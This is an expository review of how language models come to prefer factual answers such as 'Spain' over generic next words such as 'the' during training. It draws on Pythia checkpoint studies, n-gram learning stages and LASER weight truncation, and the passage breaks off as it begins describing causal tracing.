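# How factual recall emerges during language model training: from common next words to answers that depend on the prompt

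## Background: continuing a text and answering from it

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt (the text to continue) such as "Madrid is located in", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. "The" is a good candidate because it often follows "in" in English, and "Spain" is a good candidate because Madrid is in Spain. Factual recall is the ability to produce "Spain" from what the model learned in training, since the prompt doesn't mention the country. Early in training, the model favors common words such as "the", and it assigns a substantial probability to "Spain" only later.

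### Predicting the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "in" or "the" is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To write a sentence, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

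Training needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Waterloo NLP use the prompt "The cat sat on the", with probability 0.5 on "mat" and 0.01 on "dog". If the text continues with "mat", the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If it continues with "dog", the loss is about 4.6. Averaged over a text of tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, the loss is

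$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(z_{t+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_t).$$

This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If "the" comes next 60% of the time in a set of situations that the model cannot yet tell apart, the best it can do is give "the" a probability of 0.6 in all of them. A high probability on a common word can therefore result from minimizing the loss and need not be a malfunction.

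The weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, start out random. In each training step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text. An algorithm then computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, which researchers can use to test the partly trained model later. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with checkpoints for this kind of study. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers roughly 300 billion. The team saved the weights at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Even an early checkpoint can follow a lot of training, since by step 1,000, less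 than 1% of the way through the run, the model has processed 2.1 billion tokens.

### The parts of a transformer

Pythia and most of the other models in this literature are transformers. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified description of the design that is enough for what follows. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers (2,048 of them in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights), and adds information about the token's position. The result at position *t* is a vector, $x_t$. A stack of layers, 16 in the same Pythia model, then revises these vectors.

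An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position *t* it compares $x_t$ with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ts}$ that add up to 1, and adds a blend of what it finds there:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\, W x_s.$$

The matrix *W* determines what the layer carries over from each position. An attention layer usually contains several such mechanisms in parallel, called heads. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, updates each position separately by $x_t \leftarrow x_t + F(x_t)$, with the same function *F* at every position.

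Both kinds of layer add to the vector and do not replace it. The running total at a position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the total at the final position into one score $\xi_j$ for each token *j* in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

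$$p_j = \frac{e^{\xi_j}}{\sum_k e^{\xi_k}}.$$

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, "the" and "Spain" compete. The ratio between them depends only on the difference between their scores. A layer that raises the score of "the" by 2 makes "the" about 7.4 times as likely relative to "Spain", even if the support for "Spain" elsewhere in the network stays exactly as it was. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, a step that both papers leave out, so contributions add up only approximately.)

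In a standard transformer block, the feed-forward layer reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it. The Pythia models run the two layers in parallel on the same input, so a feed-forward layer can use only what attention gathered in earlier blocks. This matters when researchers try to locate where a network stores a fact.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that lets one position affect another. Without it, the model can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model with an embedding, an unembedding and no layers between them. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

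### Counting pairs of words

Prediction from the current token alone is bigram prediction, a bigram being a pair of adjacent tokens. It needs no neural network. Take these ten invented sentences as the whole of a training text:

1. Anna walked to the station.
2. Tom gave a letter to Anna.
3. The dog ran to the river.
4. Anna sent the map to Tom.
5. The boat went to the island.
6. Tom wants to sleep.
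7. The teacher spoke to the class.
8. Anna took the bus to school.
9. The road leads to the sea.
10. Tom gave the key to the guard.

A unigram model ignores everything that came before and predicts each word by its overall frequency. "The" makes up 13 of the 58 words (leaving aside capitals and full stops), so it gets a probability of 13/58, about 0.22, at every position. A bigram model looks one word back. The standard estimate, as UMass' *Basic (N-Gram) Language Models* gives it, is the count of the pair divided by the count of its first word. "To" occurs ten times and "the" follows it six times. The other four followers, "Anna", "Tom", "sleep" and "school", occur once each. So

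$$P(\text{the}\mid\text{to}) = \frac{\text{count(to the)}}{\text{count(to)}} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6,$$

and every rival stands at 0.1. Counting alone makes "the" the best guess after "to".

The bigram model also has a much lower loss than the unigram model, averaging 1.23 instead of 2.24 over the ten positions that follow "to". To get below 1.23, a model has to use words further back. Counting longer contexts would work in this tiny corpus, but only by memorization, because the word before "to" is different in every sentence and each two-word context therefore has a single example. Evidence about "to" accumulates ten times as fast as evidence about "wants to". This kind of imbalance persists in real training texts, even though they are vastly larger.

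Stanford's *Introduction to Large Language Models* explains that n-gram models (models that count runs of *n* words) learn from counts, while large language models learn by guessing the next word. A large language model stores no table of counts, but learning to guess produces something close to one. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), Chen, Bruna and Bietti call this sort of prediction a distributional association. They define it as depending only on the last token, but allow that it could extend to the last few, since some attention heads pass the preceding token along. In the wider sense, which is more useful here, a distributional association is a learned link from the last word or few words to what usually follows in the training text. The resulting prediction is a generic continuation, a word that is common after "to" or "in" regardless of the rest of the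 prompt.

Such links remain as a model improves. Trained transformers still contain *bigram subnetworks*, small sets of weights that can do basic next-token prediction on their own. *Bigram Subnetworks* reports that they make up less than 0.2% of the weights and lie mostly in the first feed-forward layer.

### One prompt, two good continuations

Most readers would expect the text "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary", because Mary and John went to the store and John is giving the drink away, which leaves Mary to receive it. The bigram table uses only the last word, "to", and predicts "the". That is also grammatical, since John might have given the drink to the cashier, but predicting "Mary" requires information from earlier in the sentence.

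Chen and colleagues gave this prompt to GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its four most likely next tokens were "Mary", "them", "the" and "John", in that order. Earlier work on the same puzzle had used "the store", which Chen and colleagues changed to "a store" so that "the" would not appear in the prompt. The model therefore could not have copied "the" or "them" from the prompt, and both plausibly came from their association with "to". The same distribution thus included both generic continuations and context-based answers, which depend on earlier words of the prompt.

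Producing "Mary" is a case of in-context recall, which means copying an answer that appears earlier in the prompt. In the simplest form, attention heads known as induction heads find the previous occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it. That rule would fail here because the earlier "to", in "went to a store", is followed by "a". In-context recall covers more than one procedure, so evidence about the simple one does not necessarily apply to producing "Mary".

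To complete "Madrid is located in", a model has to get the answer from its weights, because "Spain" is not in the prompt. The prompt supplies only a subject (Madrid) and a relation (the country it lies in). Invented names show how this differs from copying. If Mary is replaced with a name that has never appeared in any text, a model that copies well can still answer with the new name. But if Madrid is replaced with a made-up town, no model, however capable, can recall the right country, because training never put it in the weights.

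Some tasks need both abilities at once. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then gives Marie Curie and leaves a blank. The model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality, which requires stored facts about Einstein and Newton, and then recall Curie's nationality. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies a similar task and contrasts it with the usual experiments on factual recall, in which the prompt states the relation explicitly. The Madrid prompt is of this usual kind.

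### Reasoning or memory

Researchers disagree about whether factual recall is reasoning from context or retrieval of stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues class it as reasoning from context, alongside the Mary prompt, because the model has to combine the subject with the relation, while a bigram model uses only the last word, "in" or "of". They concede that it could also be regarded as retrieving a distributional association. A year earlier, Bietti and colleagues had grouped general facts with rules of syntax as "global" knowledge that the model has to store, as distinct from information that the context provides. Alberto Bietti is an author of both papers, which suggests that the labels were chosen to suit each experiment and are not findings. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats facts as stored knowledge and classes their retrieval from the weights under "parametric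 memory".

Whether factual recall is reasoning or memory affects what the gap between "the" and "Spain" means. If it is reasoning, "the" competes with "Spain" in the same way it competes with "Mary", as a habit tied to the last word against a computation over the whole prompt. One would then expect facts to become available at about the time copying does, and many of them together. If it is memory, both "the" and "Spain" are stored associations, which differ in how specific their cues are and how often they are repeated in training. The cue for "the" is a very common preposition, while the cue for "Spain" is a particular city joined to a particular relation. Facts should then be learned one at a time, the often-repeated ones first. Removing stored associations from a network might let it answer "Spain" if recall is reasoning, but could just as well delete that answer if recall is memory.

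Answering a factual prompt can depend on both the prompt and the weights. To answer "Spain" to a prompt about Madrid, attention has to bring "Madrid" and the relation together at the position where the answer is due, and the weights have to store the link to "Spain". It still seems safer to treat copying from the prompt and recall from the weights as separate abilities, and to ask which one each experiment measured.

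### What a generic word can tell us

There is good evidence about the order in which models learn ordinary word statistics. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found that predictions move toward unigram frequencies, then toward bigram frequencies, and only later reflect more of the context. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that predictions track n-grams of increasing length across more than 1,400 checkpoints. These results concern words in general, and for answers the questions are whether the generic continuation also comes first, by how many training steps and what margin of probability, and why. Another question is whether a model that gives "the" where "Spain" would answer the prompt lacks the fact.

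A generic next word often does not mean that the model lacks the fact. When Chen and colleagues let the Pythia model with 1 billion weights continue past its generic word, it wrote that Madrid is located "in the north of Spain". Madrid is near the center, but the country is right. When they ended the prompt with "in the country of", the model immediately produced "Spain".

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports weaker evidence of the same thing. Some small models almost never produced the right author of a book or founder of a company when writing freely. When asked only which of two names was more probable, the right one or a random wrong one, they scored at least 50% in every category. Guessing would also score 50%, so the lowest scores are very weak evidence. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the main obstacle to factual accuracy in frontier models is recalling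 facts already stored in their weights, especially when the facts are rare or the question reverses the usual direction.

These results come from trained models, so they do not show what it means when a model predicts "the" at the start of training. A Pythia model at step 10 has processed about 21 million tokens and has had little chance to store anything about Madrid. At step 100,000, "the" may also be the top prediction, but with "Spain" close behind it. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing "Spain" with other countries at the same checkpoint, as well as with "the".

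## Evidence from public training checkpoints: common words come before answers

The most direct way to find out when an answer becomes more likely than "the" is to give many checkpoints of the same model the same prompt and compare the probabilities. *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) does this with the Pythia model that has 1 billion weights. (This is the first version of *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025.) The paper mainly studies the effect of simplifying some of the trained weights, but it also reports results for the unaltered model, which are the ones given below. The copying test used 100 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, and the factual recall test used one prompt, "Madrid is located in".

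### Copying a name

Each of the 100 sentences had its own random pair of names. Chen and colleagues tracked the average probabilities of the correct name (the recipient's), the giver's name and the word "the".

At the start, no token stands out, because the weights are random. From about step 10 until about step 1,000, the model consistently outputs "the", and the correct name and the giver's name are about equally likely. The correct name starts to become more likely after about step 500. After about step 2,000 it is more likely than both "the" and the giver's name, and at step 14,000 it is 2.3 times as likely as "the". By step 2,000 the model has processed roughly 200 times as many tokens as it had when it began to favor "the".

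The gap between the two names is more informative than the gap between a name and "the". Both names appear in the prompt, both are grammatical after "to", and because they are random, the training text favors neither. A model that had only learned to expect a person after "gave a drink to", or to repeat any name it had just read, would raise the probability of both equally. To prefer the right one, it has to use something about the sentence, if only that the giver's name occurs twice and the other name once. The rise after step 500 is hard to interpret because the two names were still close together up to about step 1,000. The model may have been learning to repeat names in general at first, and to choose between them only later.

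Chen and colleagues suggest that the name comes late because predicting it needs several attention heads in different layers to work together, while predicting "the" needs only simple grammar. This explanation is plausible, but the curves do not test it.

### A single fact

The Madrid prompt has a similar start. "The" becomes likely at about step 10, and "Spain" becomes likely later. "Spain" does not overtake "the" in the way the correct name does, at least not by step 14,000. Chen and colleagues list the five most likely next tokens:

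| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| the | 0.499 |
| Spain | 0.079 |
| a | 0.069 |
| southern | 0.023 |
| northern | 0.021 |

The paper does not say which checkpoint produced this list, either beside it or in the appendix on the Pythia experiments. It very probably comes from step 14,000, about a tenth of the way through training, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the behavior of the finished model. The paper reports that "Spain" was 0.16 times as likely as "the" at that step, and the probabilities in the list give the same ratio (0.079 / 0.499 = 0.158).

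At the checkpoint where the copied name is 2.3 times as likely as "the", "the" is about 6 times as likely as "Spain". Some of the difference between these ratios must come from the prompts themselves. In the Mary-and-John sentences, "the" would have to introduce somebody new, but "Madrid is located in" can naturally continue with "the center of Spain" or "the Community of Madrid". We can't tell from the data how much of the difference this explains, so the ratios alone don't show that the model learns copying well before factual recall.

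### Preference and knowledge

The probability of "Spain" is the product of two quantities:

$$p(\text{Spain}) = p(\text{names a place at once}) \times p(\text{Spain}\mid\text{names a place at once}).$$

Only the second factor measures recall of the fact about Madrid, since the first depends on phrasing. Suppose one model names a place immediately 10% of the time and picks Spain in 79% of those cases, while another names a place immediately 79% of the time and picks Spain in 10% of them. Both give "Spain" a probability of 0.079, though the first model has clearly learned the fact and the second has barely begun to. Neither the ratio of "Spain" to "the" nor a curve of that ratio over training distinguishes the two models.

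"Spain" is the only country among the five most likely tokens at step 14,000. The fifth token has a probability of 0.021, and every token outside the list has at most that much, so "Spain" was more than three and a half times as likely as any other country. (This bound does not cover countries like the Netherlands, since the model would start those with "the".) The model had therefore very probably linked Madrid to Spain by that step, though it still gave "the" a higher probability. Chen and colleagues do not give such a list for earlier checkpoints, so the same comparison cannot show when the link formed.

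A link between Madrid and Spain also falls short of full factual recall. "Spain" often occurs near "Madrid" in ordinary text, so a model might raise its probability based on the topic alone, without using the words "is located in". Michaelov and colleagues found that model probabilities correlate with how similar in meaning a word is to its context, starting within the first 10 to 100 steps. They suggest that this sensitivity may partly explain why predictions agree with real-world knowledge. The published curve lacks two controls that would help here. Changing the city to Lisbon while keeping the wording would show whether the model gives "Spain" a high probability regardless of the city. Keeping Madrid but asking for something else, such as the name of its river, would show whether the model still predicts "Spain" when that answer is wrong.

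The ending "in the country of", which immediately produced "Spain", comes closer to a test of knowledge because it nearly forces the model to name a country. Chen and colleagues mention it only briefly, as a simpler alternative to altering the weights, and do not plot its results over training. Testing it on every checkpoint would take little compute. The test would be imperfect because the word "country" also tells the model which relation to use, whereas a bare "in" leaves open whether the answer is a country, a region or a continent. But if "Spain" led the other countries on this prompt at step 3,000, for example, it would be hard to argue that the model lacked the fact until "Spain" began to compete seriously with "the".

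Chen and colleagues also tried 20 other factual prompts on Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights. They report distributions for these, not training curves, so the Madrid prompt is still the only evidence for the time course of factual recall. The extra prompts share its main weakness, because all 20 end in a preposition that "the" can follow. Some of the target answers are also questionable. "The Andes Mountains extend through" has Chile as its answer, although the range crosses seven countries, and "The Nobel Prize is awarded in" has Sweden, although the Peace Prize is awarded in Norway. Two other answers, "New York Harbor" and "Bennelong Point", are longer than one token. A better set would pair each subject with a relation that has exactly one answer, and each prompt would end where the answer is the natural next word.

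The Madrid curve shows that this model ranked the generic continuation first from about step 10 and still did at step 14,000, when the right country already ranked second. We can't tell from the curve when the model learned the fact.

### Word frequencies, then word pairs

There is much broader evidence that common words come first. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models from scratch, each with the GPT-2 design and 124 million weights, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At several checkpoints, they had the models continue 100 pieces of text. Before training, the output is a random string of words. At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens are "the", a comma or a period. By step 1,000, the models produce short stock phrases, and 86.5% of the continuations contain "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly write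 coherent sentences.

The 99.8% comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.3, so it is not a probability that the models assigned. This setting exaggerates the lead of likely tokens, so that a token twice as probable as another comes out about ten times as often. The team's comparison with n-gram models avoids this problem by using surprisal, which is the loss on a single token with the logarithm taken in base 2. They measured it on a million tokens that the models had not seen in training, then computed how closely it correlated with the surprisal of models that count runs of one to five words. The correlation with plain word frequency peaked near step 1,000, followed by the correlations with two-, three-, four- and five-word counts, in that order.

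At step 10, Pythia might predict "the" after "in" because "the" often follows "in", or only because "the" is common everywhere. Chen and colleagues tried to confirm the link with prepositions by giving three Pythia models 30 bare prepositions and 40 unfinished sentences ending in a preposition. In all three models, "the" was among the top predictions from around step 10, which they took as a learned association between a preposition and "the". But a model that had learned only word frequencies would also rank "the" near the top. Because all 70 inputs ended in prepositions, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. That would require prompts ending in words that "the" rarely follows, such as "my". The first predictions of "the" may well reflect frequency alone, with the link to "in" learned some steps later.

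*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of when the change happens. The team counted single tokens and pairs of tokens in the Pile, the corpus that Pythia was trained on, and generated artificial text from the counts. For the text made from pairs, the table of pair counts (a bigram table) is the best possible predictor, so anything a model has learned about grammar or topic can only make its predictions worse. The team then measured the loss on this text at each checkpoint for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights.

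The loss on the artificial text fell to a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The low came earlier on text made from single-token frequencies than on text made from pairs. This would be expected if the models learn word frequencies first, then pairs, and then start to rely on longer contexts, which the artificial text lacks. Changing the random starting weights made very little difference. In two small models, a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises to its full value) did not consistently change the shape of the loss curve either.

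Both this experiment and the test with 100 sentences used Pythia, so their step counts are comparable. The loss on bigram text rises from about step 256 to step 1,024, and the correct name starts to climb after about step 500. The models therefore move away from bigram prediction around the same time that earlier words in the prompt begin to influence the answer. This is consistent with a general shift toward using context, but the two changes may have different causes.

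Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall in loss, after step 1,024, to in-context learning rather than a return to bigram prediction. In-context learning here means that a model predicts a text better as it reads more of it. In the largest Pythia model, early checkpoints had the same loss at all positions in the text. By step 1,000, loss fell somewhat over the course of the single-token text, and after step 8,000 it also fell over the course of the bigram text. The model seems to adapt to the strange statistics of what it is reading. The team acknowledges that its evidence for this explanation is a coincidence in timing.

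In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models lose some of their early n-gram knowledge as more sophisticated features replace it, and that large models have enough capacity to keep both. If so, a large model should still strongly associate "in" with "the" long after it has learned where Madrid is.

Michaelov and colleagues extended the comparison to other kinds of network by training a Pythia-type transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds for each. Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running summary of the text and have no transformer-style attention layers. All three models passed through the n-gram stages in the same order. From step 80 onward, their log-probabilities for individual words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between different architectures.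 Because the order is the same without standard attention, the division of labor between attention and feed-forward layers cannot be the whole reason that common words come first. Explanations often appeal to this division, and they may be right for transformers.

The study also found that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity to the context account for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models give to words. But names such as "Spain" and "Mary" were never tested, because the test sentences contained no capitalized words after the first and the tested word was always the fifth or later. The 98% figure therefore does not show that facts have almost no effect. The best evidence for the n-gram stages comes from this text without names, so it does not directly establish where the answers to factual prompts fall in the sequence.

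These models are small by 2026 standards, and the largest has 12 billion weights. None of the studies discussed here includes OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, newer open models from the Allen Institute for AI that also have public checkpoints. The n-gram stages probably occur in the same order in those models, since the order hardly depends on size, training text or architecture. There is much less reason to expect the stages to occur at the same step counts.

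### Dating an ability from checkpoints

Step counts are hard to compare even between the older models. One step covers about 33,000 tokens in the runs of Chang and colleagues and 2.1 million in Pythia, 64 times as many. The predictions of Chang and colleagues' models came closest to plain word frequencies near step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. Pythia had processed that much by step 16, well before its low point on the artificial text. Counting tokens instead of steps does not solve the problem, because a model also needs a certain number of updates to learn anything, however much text goes into each one.

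The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely these changes can be dated. On Pythia's schedule, "about step 10" means somewhere around steps 8 and 16, and there are no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where the model processes as many tokens as in all its earlier training. The correct name moves into the lead at around this time, and the curve doesn't show whether it did so gradually or within a hundred steps. Chang and colleagues criticized such uneven schedules and increased the distance between checkpoints smoothly, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. But their first checkpoint after the start is at step 100, when the output is already almost entirely "the" and punctuation.

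The choice of measure can change the estimated date of learning much more than the spacing between checkpoints does. If a model gets credit only when the right answer is its top prediction, Pythia fails the Madrid prompt at step 14,000 just as it does at step 10, although "Spain" has risen from a negligible probability to second place. Chang and colleagues use a far more lenient criterion, counting a token as acquired once its surprisal has fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest value it ever reaches. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives 15.6 bits. If "Spain" never rose above a probability of 0.079, or 3.7 bits, the halfway point would be 9.6 bits, a probability of about 0.1%. The model would then have acquired "Spain" while "the" was still several hundred times as likely. Both criteria are defensible, but they could easily give dates thousands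 of steps apart on the same curve.

Averages also hide sudden changes. Chang and Bergen's earlier work on word acquisition averaged each word over all its contexts. When Chang and colleagues followed individual tokens in individual contexts, they found sudden rises and drops that were surprisingly consistent across runs. An example's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of the other examples. If the same is true of Pythia, the Madrid curve would look much the same in a new run with different random initial weights, but it could still be a poor guide to the curves for Lisbon or Oslo. Testing more facts would then be much more informative than repeating the run.

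Models are most alike at the "the" stage. Chang and colleagues found that their five runs agreed most closely almost exactly when they matched plain word frequencies, then drifted apart until about the five-word stage, and slowly came together again. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2025 analysis by Fehlauer and colleagues that found the same pattern in Pythia models that started from different random weights, though the smaller ones converged less at the end. Trott's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that all the models learn the same simple statistics first and then generalize in slightly different ways.

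This evidence does not identify a cause. When two things change at the same point in training, one may cause the other or both may result from something else, and many things change in Pythia at around step 1,000. Trott gives an example from his work with a collaborator on words with two senses, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models' ability to separate the senses improved sharply from about step 1,000. At the same time, some attention heads in one layer of the smallest Pythia model began to attend to the adjective that distinguishes the senses. This suggested that the heads might contribute to the ability, but did not show that the model used them. So Trott and his collaborator disabled the heads at every checkpoint. This reduced performance more than disabling random heads did, except at the early checkpoints, where the model did not yet have the ability. Disabling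 the heads never removed the ability completely, and it had a smaller effect in larger models because other heads had much the same function.

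## Evidence from altering trained models: where generic words and facts are stored

Checkpoint curves show when "the" and "Spain" become likely, but not which weights produce them. To find those weights, researchers change part of a trained network and see which predictions change, as Trott and his collaborator did when they disabled attention heads. If removing some weights makes "the" much less likely but doesn't change the probability of "Spain", those weights probably helped produce "the".

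### Simplifying a weight matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced an alteration called LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. It replaces one weight matrix with a much simpler one and leaves the rest of the network alone, with no further training. The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix *W* into a sum of simple pieces:

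$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r\ge 0.$$

When the matrix acts on a vector *x*, each piece takes the component of *x* along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output. Rank truncation keeps the *k* pieces with the largest singular values and drops the rest. No other matrix made of *k* such pieces is closer to the original. But a piece with a small singular value can matter for a particular prompt if that prompt's vector has a large component along $v_i$.

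Applying LASER requires choosing a type of matrix, a layer and the fraction of pieces to keep. Each layer has four matrices in its attention part and two in its feed-forward part: an input matrix that reads the residual stream and an output matrix that writes to it. For most tasks, Sharma and colleagues tried both feed-forward matrices in every layer with seven fractions between 0.9 and 0.01, which gives 392 settings in a model with 28 layers. They picked the setting with the highest accuracy on 20% of the questions and reported its accuracy on the other 80%.

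### What the removed weights contribute

The most detailed tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers that was trained on the Pile, and CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts with three phrasings each. The best setting kept 40 of the 4,096 pieces (about 1%) of the input matrix in the last feed-forward layer. (The paper elsewhere gives the number of pieces kept as 4.) With this setting, GPT-J's top prediction was correct for 24.0% of prompts, up from 13.1%. The other two models gained only 2 percentage points, with RoBERTa rising from 17.3% to 19.3% and Llama 2 from 35.6% to 37.6%.

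Truncating attention matrices in GPT-J changed little. Truncating early feed-forward matrices made the answers worse, and truncation improved them only from around layer 20.

On the questions that truncation corrected, the full model had often answered with a generic word such as "the", "a" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues instead kept only the pieces that LASER removes, the model answered the same questions with either a generic word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They hypothesize that the full matrix holds several conflicting answers, which together produce a generic word. They describe the evidence for the wrong answers as anecdotal. A simpler explanation is that the removed weights directly support common words.

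The removed weights also help the model predict ordinary text. When Sharma and colleagues truncated an input matrix in GPT-J, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on ordinary text rose from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase in loss of about 0.04 per token. This small increase is what one would expect from weakening predictions of common words that are often correct.

### The Madrid prompt after truncation

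Chen and colleagues applied LASER to the Pythia model with 1 billion weights. For "Madrid is located in", they truncated the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer and kept 1.25% of it, or 25 of 2,048 pieces. The layer can then respond to only 25 directions in the vector it reads. The table compares the result with a calculation that assumes truncation only lowered the probabilities of "the" and "a". The calculation redistributes the two words' lost probability to all other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities.

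| Next token | Full model | After truncation | If only "the" and "a" lost support |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

"Spain" goes from 0.16 times as likely as "the" to 11.3 times as likely. Suppressing the two generic words alone would raise the probability of "Spain" to 0.178, a little under half of the actual increase. "Southern" and "northern" end up close to the probabilities that suppression alone would give them, so something else also raised the probability of "Spain".

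Truncation shifted the gap between the softmax scores of "Spain" and "the" by about 4.2 in favor of "Spain". Measured against all the tokens other than "the", "a" and "Spain", the score of "the" fell by about 3.5 and the score of "Spain" rose by about 0.7. Truncation therefore worked mainly by suppressing "the". The smaller rise might be specific to Spain or might apply to every country, and we can't tell which because the published list contains no other country.

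For the 100 Mary-and-John sentences, Chen and colleagues truncated the input matrix in the 11th of the model's 16 layers, keeping 16 pieces. At step 14,000, this raised the ratio of the correct name to "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. The model's support for "the" after "to" in these sentences may therefore come from a different layer than its support for "the" after "in" in the Madrid prompt.

### Recovering an answer or suppressing a word

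Truncation adds no information about Madrid, so if "Spain" ranks first afterward, the remaining weights must already have contained the link to Spain. But the full model already ranked "Spain" well above other countries, so truncation changed the model's top prediction and did not uncover a hidden fact.

The CounterFact results are open to the same doubt. GPT-J's average loss on the correct answer fell from 5.78 to 5.05, so the typical probability of that answer roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.6%. Removing generic words that held about half of the total probability would also double the probability of every other token. The number of correct top predictions could then rise sharply without any change in how the model ranks possible answers against each other. Sharma and colleagues also found that the gains were largest for facts whose subject and answer seldom appear together in the Pile.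 Truncation may recover weakly learned facts, but weakly learned answers are also the most likely to rank just below "the".

Other tasks suggest that truncation does more than suppress common words. In FEVER, a benchmark of true and false claims, the score depends only on whether the model gives more probability to "true" or to "false", so the probability of "the" doesn't affect it. Truncation still raised GPT-J's accuracy from 50.2% to 56.2% and Llama 2's from 59.3% to 64.5%. On a task of naming a person's gender from a short biography, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%. A jump that large might come from removing a preference for one of the two labels rather than from recovering knowledge.

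The paper also found that removing the layer completely can give better results than leaving it whole, but worse results than truncating it, so the few components that truncation keeps contribute something to the answers. Setting the smallest weights in late feed-forward layers to zero produced a similar improvement, so the benefit doesn't depend on singular values in particular.

The search for settings also limits what can be concluded from these results. The best layer in GPT-J was the last one for CounterFact, the 15th for the gender task and the 8th for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Chen and colleagues also searched for the best layer, matrix and fraction for each model and task, and they list no separate validation prompts among their settings. With hundreds of possible settings and a single prompt, some setting would probably lower the model's score for "the" by chance.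 Chance seems a less likely explanation because the best setting for factual prompts used the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer in all three Pythia models they tested, and because truncation lowered the score for "the" relative to the right answers on the 20 additional prompts.

Chen and colleagues also tested truncation on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The models saw some worked examples and then wrote out their reasoning. Truncation kept only 2% of the pieces of the output matrix in a late feed-forward layer. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after truncation.

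| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

The table is weak evidence that LASER improves reasoning. Truncation helped every model when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt when it had four or eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may help by removing spurious associations, but if those associations interfered with reasoning in general, removing them should also help in the standard setting. Only Phi-3's gain with one example is large, and adding a second example raised its accuracy more than truncation did (72.2% against 66.1%). More examples may guide the model as the ending "in the country of" does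 for Madrid, in which case truncation would only do harm.

### How a trained model recalls a fact

Truncation says more about "the" than about the source of "Spain". For that, researchers follow a fact through the network while the model answers. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a technique called causal tracing in 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs:

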